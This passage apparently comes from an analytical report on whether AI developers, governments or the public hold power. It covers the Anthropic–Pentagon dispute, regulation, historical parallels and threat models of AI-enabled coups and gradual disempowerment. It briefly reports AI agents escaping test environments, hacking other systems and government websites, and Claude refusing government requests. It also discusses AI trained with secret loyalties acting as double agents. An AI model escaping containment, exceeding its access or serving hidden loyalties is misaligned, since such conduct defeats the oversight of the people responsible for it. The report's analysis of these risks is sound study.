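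The Meta case is the weakest, because in 2016 one state was attacking another and Meta only owned the platform. The evidence that the interference helped Trump comes partly from betting markets, which record what gamblers expected rather than how people voted. Still, the main point, that these relationships change, has held up well. The administration that promoted Stargate in 2025 was fighting Anthropic a year later. The scheme cannot show whether the parties wanted the relationship. DeepSeek may censor its models willingly or because it has no choice, and the scheme would count either as strengthening the state.

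### Who can object and who pays

Conflict theorists answer that harmony often depends on who is able to object. When New Haven demolished its Oak Street neighbourhood to build a road, hundreds of poor families had to move. They were too badly organised to count among the groups that won or lost decisions in Dahl's study. The city had several days of riots in August 1967, six years after his book appeared. A researcher who looked only at organised demands would have had little warning of the riots, though they also had other causes. Likewise, the partnership between DeepSeek and the Chinese state looks smooth partly because the people it helps to watch cannot sue or vote against it.

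They also answer that people who share a risk may not share the gains from taking it. Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. An investor who expects to make a billion dollars from it might accept that risk, while a nurse who expects only cheaper tax software would not. Their choices differ even though both would lose the same thing in a disaster and neither has misjudged the odds.

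Even people who agree to avoid a danger have to decide how much each of them will contribute. When the two groups of boys in the Robbers Cave experiment, the Eagles and the Rattlers, needed $15 to rent the film *Treasure Island*, an Eagle proposed that the Rattlers pay $10 and the Eagles nothing, and a Rattler proposed that the Eagles pay for all of it. They settled on $3.50 from each group, with the camp paying the rest. Because two Eagles had gone home by then, each remaining Eagle owed 39 cents and each Rattler owed 31.

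Governments would find it much harder to divide a limit on AI. Suppose the United States had 75 units of computing capacity and China 15, in line with their shares in 2025, and they agreed to halve the total to 45. If each halved its own capacity, the United States would keep 37.5 units and China 7.5. If they split the total equally, each would have 22.5, so the United States would give up 70 per cent of its capacity while China expanded by half. Both governments could fear losing control of AI and still refuse the plan that favoured the other.

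## Who prevails when an AI developer and a government disagree

To halve their computing capacity, the United States and China would each have to make their own companies obey. Weberians and realists expect governments to succeed because they have the law and a monopoly on legitimate force, while a developer has little to bargain with except a product the government may want. Marxists expect the companies' owners to steer the government instead, and elite theorists such as Mills expect the leaders of both to merge into one group. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's warning that power is passing from governments to a handful of companies and individuals.

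Power can be observed only when someone resists it, so the best test of these predictions so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks.

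Anthropic's terms limited how the military could use Claude, and in September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic later told the courts it had then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complains that Anthropic also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

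Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without people, and that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democracy. The Pentagon replied that it wanted to do neither, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Unlike a company, an elected president answers to voters for the use of force. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, similarly said operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department.

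In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise government orders, but he chose a ban instead. On 27 February he and President Trump announced on social media that the government would drop Anthropic, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's orders told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

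The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the announcement. The US military kept using Claude in the war, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report published by MyJoyOnline. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that grew out of the project Google's staff had protested against in 2018. Analysts used it to sort intelligence and identify possible targets. Hegseth had given the military six months to stop using Claude, but the Pentagon did not announce that it had done so until 5 October, more than a month late.

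### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked part of the ban while the case continued. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the rest. It thought that having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war would be worse than a financial loss to one company.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech because it wanted to make a public example of the company.

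The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive makes no difference. The Pentagon also had practical grounds for concern. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also argued about whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The judges accepted that a defence system built on Claude might fail when the military needed it.

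The majority rejected the free speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's campaign for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that under the ruling a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official threat to national security.

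On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could affect every government contractor and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice rules. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings in which a smaller panel sided with the president's administration. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Anthropic has a realistic chance.

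### What each side got

The Pentagon is rid of a supplier it distrusted, but it never got Claude without the two limits. Anthropic kept them but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Neither court considered whether the government could force the company to remove the limits. In Weber's terms, each side had enough power to end the relationship, but neither had authority over the other.

Google, xAI and OpenAI signed new contracts with the Pentagon while the dispute was in court, and some military departments now use OpenAI's tools much more widely. But OpenAI says its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, those two uses alone can't explain why the Pentagon banned Anthropic. The deeper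 disagreement may have been over who decides when a contract is unclear. OpenAI says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. We can't tell whether OpenAI won terms that Anthropic was refused without seeing how its contracts settle disagreements during an operation.

The ban has hurt Anthropic less than Hegseth's original order might have. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion, about ten thousand times the value of its Pentagon contract. A ban on all business with defence contractors would have been far more dangerous, because Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from Amazon, a defence contractor. Lin's ruling removed that threat. Weberians who expect "the state" to win should say which part of it they mean, because a judge protected Anthropic from the president.

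Other parts of the government still want what Anthropic sells. On 1 December the company opened Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds security flaws, to vetted public-sector teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) adds that some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. Trump, who had ordered every agency to drop Anthropic, met Amodei twice in one week around the end of September and called him "fantastic". Michael, however, went on television the day after the company's stock market debut and still called it a supply chain risk.

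The government did prevail in June, when Anthropic obeyed its order to cut off foreign users. Stopping a company from selling something is evidently easier than making it build something, because it takes an order and the threat of punishment, not the cooperation of engineers who may resign.

### Regulators in China, Europe and America

China has shown how quickly a government can act against a company when courts do not restrain it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing Chinese regulators of stifling innovation. Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest such sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma, and on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. In April 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2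 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. It also made Ant reorganise under central bank supervision, and Ma later gave up control of Ant.

This case strongly supports the realist view, but the government's campaign also did economic damage. Alibaba lost most of its market value over the next two years, partly for other reasons such as China's Covid lockdowns, and private investment in technology suffered. As growth slowed, officials eased the campaign, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a public meeting with business leaders. Alibaba is now one of China's main AI developers. Block's argument that governments avoid frightening investors therefore seems to apply in China too, though only after the Party had demonstrated its power over business.

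The European Union's legal powers over AI developers exceed its practical leverage, because the leading developers are foreign. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would face a fine of at most €1.5 billion, which it could pay. Losing the European market would harm the developer much more, but it would also harm the European businesses that use its model.

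On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate what developers sell in Europe but not the experiments that worry it most.

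In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company told investors that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026), and California's attorney general sued it in November over how it tests its models. None of these cases has yet produced a penalty, so they are evidence that governments are willing to confront developers but not that they will win.

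The White House took a much gentler approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises it as self-regulation with a presidential signature. The accord is only "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone.

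The administration has since made the accord somewhat firmer. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, asked Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents, so the official who fought Anthropic will help decide what the company must report. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that, according to a White House statement on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have promised to meet these deadlines, but apparently no law requires them to.

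The accord fits the Marxist prediction better than anything in the Pentagon dispute, since the companies helped write rules that nobody can enforce against them. There are also signs of the merger that elite theorists expect. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that senior officials had discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had raised the idea of OpenAI voluntarily giving up some shares. The government had already taken about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Owning shares in OpenAI would give the government influence over the company and a financial reason not to interfere with it.

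### A company that ruled a country

The East India Company is the best historical example of a private company with the powers of a state. English merchants founded it in 1600 under a royal charter that gave them a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers.

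Parliament could have stopped this but preferred at first to share the proceeds. From 1767 the company paid the British government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. Parliament got its first real hold over the company only after 1772, when a famine in Bengal, high military spending and a credit crisis in London left the company unable to pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 passed a law to supervise its rule in India. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers, and later laws ended its trading monopolies. The Crown took over in 1858.

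The realists were right that the state would win, but it took 85 years from the first of these laws. The company's owners still did well, because an act of 1833 guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year out of Indian taxes, which they received until 1874, long after the company had stopped governing. A Marxist could fairly say that the state took over the company's work and protected its shareholders. Which of the two won mattered less to the Indian taxpayers, who funded the dividend under both.

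Like the East India Company in 1772, AI companies depend on other people's money. If the AI boom ended and a developer needed a rescue, the government could demand far more from that developer than it can now. But the East India Company expanded only as fast as ships and armies could move, so Parliament had decades to discover what was happening and respond.

### Whether a company could outgrow its government

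A modern government might have only months to act. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, starts from the fact that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. If models improve by one step a month, a company that is three months ahead leads by three steps. If its AI then takes over the research and makes progress ten times as fast, the company will be 30 steps ahead after three months, when its rivals reach the level it had when the AI took over.

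Cotra thinks such a company could become more powerful than its government in two ways. It could sell its AI to the army and the police, who would need it because nothing weaker could defend them against other AI. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to the company, the government would be relying on double agents. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

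Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent this, but Cotra worries that a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. She instead proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that they did both.

Both rules have drawbacks. The first would have forced Anthropic to sell its Mythos models to anyone, including criminals looking for software flaws to exploit. The second would shift power from the company's executives to whoever makes and interprets the law. Under the second rule, a model might also have to carry out a lawful military request that its developer objected to, which is close to what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic.

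A reader called Linch replied that the government was much more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part, and to dictate how they train their models and when they release them. That would give the government the same dangerous power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists three ways AI could help a small group seize power: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A president could use any of them as easily as a chief executive could.

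Cotra's argument also assumes that a lead in AI would bring every other kind of power. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political power, which people can convert into one another but often hold separately. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* gives the example of a powerful FBI official who may be neither rich nor famous. Similarly, Musk failed to stop a budget bill while he was the richest person in the world. AI could make power easier to convert by designing weapons or running campaigns, but a company would still have to build the factories and drones on land that a government controls.

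*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes in which a national leader takes part make up most of the 23 per cent. In the likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the next likeliest, a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the government can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

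These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. A reader who thinks there is an even chance of both would halve the 23 per cent to about 11.5, then add whatever risk they see in other futures. The figures combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the numbers, because it follows from an argument that others can check.

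The weakest part of that argument is the claim that governments can see what companies are doing. Görgen notes that OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission around the middle of the year. A government that takes months to learn that an AI has been in its own websites could easily miss a breakthrough inside a company's research department. The 8 per cent is also about a third of the total, which is too large a share to dismiss Cotra's concern. In the estimate's second-largest route, the leaders of the company and the government could win together at everyone else's expense, so asking which of the two would win may be the wrong question.

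### Evidence that would settle the question

The Pentagon could ban Anthropic and still get AI models from three other suppliers. A better test of who prevails would be a case in which only one company had a model the military badly needed and refused to supply it. If the government invoked the Defense Production Act and the engineers did the work, Weber and the realists would be right. If the government accepted the company's terms, or if the engineers quit and the project failed, that would show that force and law are not enough to obtain this technology.

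If the full appeals court lets the ruling stand, any future administration can threaten a developer with the same label, and the threat may work even if no one carries it out. Other developers would then drop limits on military use before the government asked. Researchers could look for this by comparing the companies' published usage policies from before and after the decision.

An order to withdraw a popular model would be the key test in Europe. If the developer changed the model to comply, the Commission would have shown real power over a company based abroad. If the Commission gave way after complaints from European businesses that depended on the model, that would support Block's version of Marxism. The American accord will face a smaller test early in 2027, when an outside auditor may find fault with a profitable model. The Marxist view would gain support if the company released the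 model anyway without consequence, and lose support if the company held it back.

If the government does take a stake in OpenAI, observers could look for a merger between the two by comparing how regulators treat OpenAI and its rivals after similar incidents. Deciding between Cotra and Forethought's author would require knowing how far the best model inside a company is ahead of the best model the government can use, and how long officials take to find out about a new capability. Few outsiders can now measure either. If officials routinely tested new models before a company used them for its own research, the company would find it hard to become more powerful than its government unnoticed. Cotra's scenario would become much more likely if officials learned of each model only at its release while the company's internal lead kept growing.

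## Whether rulers and owners will still need other people

Whether presidents or chief executives prevail, they can do little without soldiers, clerks, engineers and taxpayers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Many people who write about AI believe the public owes most of its political power to this leverage and will lose it once AI can do the work. Others doubt that the public would let that happen without resisting.

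### Why rulers have depended on the ruled

The governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, yet they usually obey. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume concluded that rulers are supported only by opinion, meaning people's beliefs about whether the government benefits them and has a right to rule. He thought this was true even of tyrants, since a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals but still had to persuade his guards. AI guards that needed no persuading would remove a limit that Hume believed every government faced.

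The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, turned this idea into advice for protesters. Rulers need authority, helpers, skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish, and Sharp argued that they get all of these from people who cooperate. Even punishment requires willing police. If enough people stop cooperating, and hold out under punishment, the government falls. Protesters have to act through organised groups such as unions or churches, because otherwise rulers can deal with them one at a time, as Mosca also noticed.

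Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects leaves out capitalism, bureaucracy and technology. Factory workers could in principle walk out and produce elsewhere, but the police would evict them from anyone else's property, and their employer would soon hire replacements. Refusing to work therefore hurts an employer only when replacements are scarce, and AI may make them plentiful.

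### Why elites gave people votes

In the nineteenth century, European elites gave votes to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did it to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first reform bill, gave Parliament much the same reason in 1831. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the choice of votes over money to a commitment problem: rulers can promise to share their wealth, but they have no reason to keep the promise once the crowds have gone home.

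Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the poor receive 30. A revolt would permanently reduce output to 60, but the poor would receive all of it. If a revolt is certain to succeed, the rulers have to offer the poor something better than 60 to prevent it. Suppose also that taxes can raise the poor's income to 70 at most, because beyond that the rich would hide their money.

If the poor can revolt only one year in ten, the rulers will pay them 70 in that year and 30 in the other nine, an average of 34. The poor would do better to revolt. With the vote, they can take 70 every year, so they accept it rather than revolt, and the rulers keep 30 instead of losing everything.

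The poor are less likely to get the vote if they are well organised. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, the rulers could satisfy them without offering them the vote, by paying about 64 in each of those years, an average of just over 60. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, gave its workers a welfare state before it gave them real democracy.

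In their model a revolt always succeeds. Suppose instead that automated police and soldiers cut its chance of success to 0.4, and that rebels who fail get nothing. A revolt is then worth 0.4 × 60 = 24 to the poor, less than the 30 they already have, so the rulers don't need to concede anything. They could even cut the poor's income to 25 without making a revolt worthwhile, or to just over 3 if the chance of success fell to 0.05.

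Automation might also make a revolt more rewarding. Revolutions do economic damage partly by disrupting people's work, whereas captured robots could keep working. If a successful revolt left 90 instead of 60, even a 0.4 chance of success would be worth 36, and the rulers would have to concede again. They would therefore have a strong motive to build machines that stop working if captured.

Elites may have extended the vote for reasons other than fear of revolt. Their values may have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have forced the change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three played a part, especially in extending the vote to women, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason poor men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Britain's 1832 reform only partly fits this account, because it left about 813,000 people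 with the vote and 23 million without it, including nearly all the labourers who had rioted. If changed values were part of the reason for extending the vote, people might keep it even after they could no longer threaten revolt.

Commitment problems also help wasteful institutions last, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize. A dictator might be willing to retire on a pension, for example, but cannot be sure that the next government will pay it. A developer that promises to share its future profits with humanity asks the public to take a similar risk, because there may be nobody able to enforce the promise once the profits arrive.

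### If AI does the work and the guarding

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. People influence companies and governments deliberately when they shop, strike and vote, but also simply by being needed. Companies make what people want because people earn the money to buy it, and governments built schools partly because they needed educated workers and soldiers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, companies that keep their staff will lose to rivals that don't. Governments will come to rely on taxing AI profits and will have less reason to educate or consult anyone, even if elections continue.

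One remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem to the government, which would have economic power over people who live on its payments without depending on them economically. But pensioners already live largely on such payments, and few politicians dare to offend them. Votes can evidently protect people who no longer work, at least in countries where the government also depends on other people's work.

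Most theories in this report predict that somebody will win. Kulveit and colleagues think that the owners could lose power too, because AI would make decisions too fast and in too much detail for anyone to supervise. They add that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect a few people to stay in charge and lose interest in the rest. They think powerful organisations look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. AI could remove the first reason, as oil has done in some countries. Countries rich in oil or minerals often leave most of their people poor, which economists call the "resource curse".

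Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

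Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion and had to win people over. Neither government needed its people's taxes, so the comparison suggests that fear of revolt can be enough to make a ruler build hospitals. If so, replacing soldiers with AI would endanger the public more than replacing accountants.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a democracy with strong unions before it found oil in 1969, and it has spread the benefits widely. But most Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their government has never had to decide whether to look after people it did not need.

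Large projects have also needed large staffs. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such a project has to convince the staff that it is at least tolerable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar says that labour is valuable but cannot be seized. A ruler can lock up a surgeon but cannot take over the surgeon's skill. Hadshar's concern is AI that can eventually do nearly all human work, and Hadshar would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level.

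By September 2026 the argument had also appeared on OpenAI's blog. Dean Ball, who leads a team at the company on how free societies should adapt to AI, wrote that political power has always depended on a bargain with the people who work and fight, and that it may soon not depend on one. He was giving his own view, not the company's. He doesn't want to give everyone the most powerful AI, because one malicious person might then harm millions. He would prefer a balance in which no company or small group can dominate the others.

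A balance of power among rulers and owners may not help the public much. Medieval barons often kept their kings in check, but peasants gained little from it. Several AI companies and a government could restrain one another in the same way without any of them needing voters.

### Whether people would resist in time

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in such scenarios society slides into disaster without a fight. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every change makes the next one worse, and hardly anyone organises to stop it. He cites Dahrendorf as one of the theorists they should have used. Jedlička can imagine two hostile camps, people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost jobs or independence to it.

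Jedlička also argues that people may fight over AI before it can do what they fear. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it, and workers who blame AI for their dismissal may revolt even if the real cause was bad management. The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break caused by such expectations.

Some mathematical models have the same gap. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which models people's welfare under automation, treats the strength of automation's effect on inequality as constant. According to its list of limitations, inequality can in reality cause political unrest, which then slows automation.

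Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that AI would help the police predict unrest. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. As the section on realism explained, a state that will soon be much weaker has a reason to fight now. Workers who expect to lose their leverage have a similar reason, but they must first organise, whereas a state already has a government that can decide to fight. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this difficulty by treating the poor as a single player.

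*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, gives each side some support. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system rigged. This link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status, so an income from the government might not satisfy them. But people who thought AI likely to take their own job would give it up for a smaller guaranteed income, which looks more like resignation than revolt. Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, could not tell whether fear of AI caused any of these attitudes.

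Jedlička's historical cases are also mixed. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their trades. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the machines stayed. Farm labourers did somewhat better in the Swing Riots of 1830. They destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and many farmers did not replace them for years, though the courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. These cases support Jedlička's claim that new machines provoke revolts, but they also support Kulveit and colleagues, because the government won as long as it had enough loyal soldiers.

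The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 was more successful. About 11,500 writers took part, and actors joined them in July. The contract the writers won allows AI, but studios cannot make a writer use it or treat its output as a writer's work, and they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. But AI could not yet write a usable film script, so the studios had no replacement for the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues would expect people to win in those circumstances.

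The American dockworkers are a better case for Jedlička, because some foreign ports already run largely on automatic cranes and vehicles. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a large pay rise and, a few months later, limits on automation. The ports had not yet installed the machines, so the workers still had the leverage to win these terms.

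### Jobs, wages and strikes in 2026

So far, AI has taken little of most workers' leverage. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), US unemployment was 4.0 per cent, which is low by historical standards, although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

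Companies' explanations are not very reliable, since a chief executive would rather credit AI than admit to weak sales. Some cuts are large, though. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites the software company Salesforce, whose chief executive confirmed 4,000 job losses in 2025 and said AI had reduced the need for staff. Still, the overall figures fit the predictions of the optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), who expect most workers to keep AI-assisted versions of their jobs or retrain.

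Layoff figures don't count people whom companies never hired, and Drago and Laine predicted that companies would cut junior hiring first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found early signs of this in American payroll data. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022.

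Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Kulveit and colleagues had warned that people would stop learning skills before AI had fully mastered them, which would lead AI to replace them sooner. A weak job market for programmers could also reduce enrolment without this self-reinforcing effect.

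Labour's share of income is harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. A narrower official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to just under 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed it on imports, weaker unions and earlier machines. AI may speed up the decline, but labour's share alone cannot show how much AI has contributed.

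American workers also strike much less than they used to. The US government counted 31 work stoppages involving 1,000 or more workers in 2024, compared with 470 in 1952. Unemployment was low in both years, so the drop is hard to explain by competition from the unemployed, the "reserve army" that Marx thought kept workers' demands in check.

AI has advanced furthest inside the companies that make it. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September 2026, as Infobae reported the following month. The company also estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

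If the trend continues, AI researchers could lose their leverage sooner than nurses or electricians. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were able to bring Altman back by threatening to leave, because the company was worth little without them. For a time, a researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents may be even harder to replace. But once the agents can direct one another, a walkout would harm the company far less.

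### When leverage would be seen to fail

The clearest test of whether rulers and owners still need other people would be a long strike by skilled workers whose jobs AI can do. In a precedent from before AI, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors and military controllers kept enough planes flying for the government to hold out.

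One defeat of this kind would prove little, because unions have always lost some strikes. If unions kept losing in jobs that AI had just learned to do but kept winning elsewhere, that would strongly support Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička would have the better case if replaceable workers still won by other means, such as persuading voters to require human staff. Voters have already used local ballots to obstruct data centres.

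Government revenue and spending provide another test of the intelligence curse. Taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supplied about 84 per cent of American federal revenue in 2024, and corporation tax about 11 per cent. The curse would look real if AI companies began to supply most of the revenue and spending on schools and health then fell while the government grew richer. If that spending rose too, votes or values would be protecting people the government no longer needed.

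People can also lose leverage over governments for reasons that have little to do with AI. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), found that about 65 per cent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth thinks the rate fell because governments learned to handle protest and movements relied too much on street demonstrations. Attributing later failures to AI would require showing that they went beyond this earlier decline.

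Hume's point about guards still held in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament, but many of them carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly. Legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours. Armed robots would have carried out the same orders without hesitation unless someone had designed them to hesitate.

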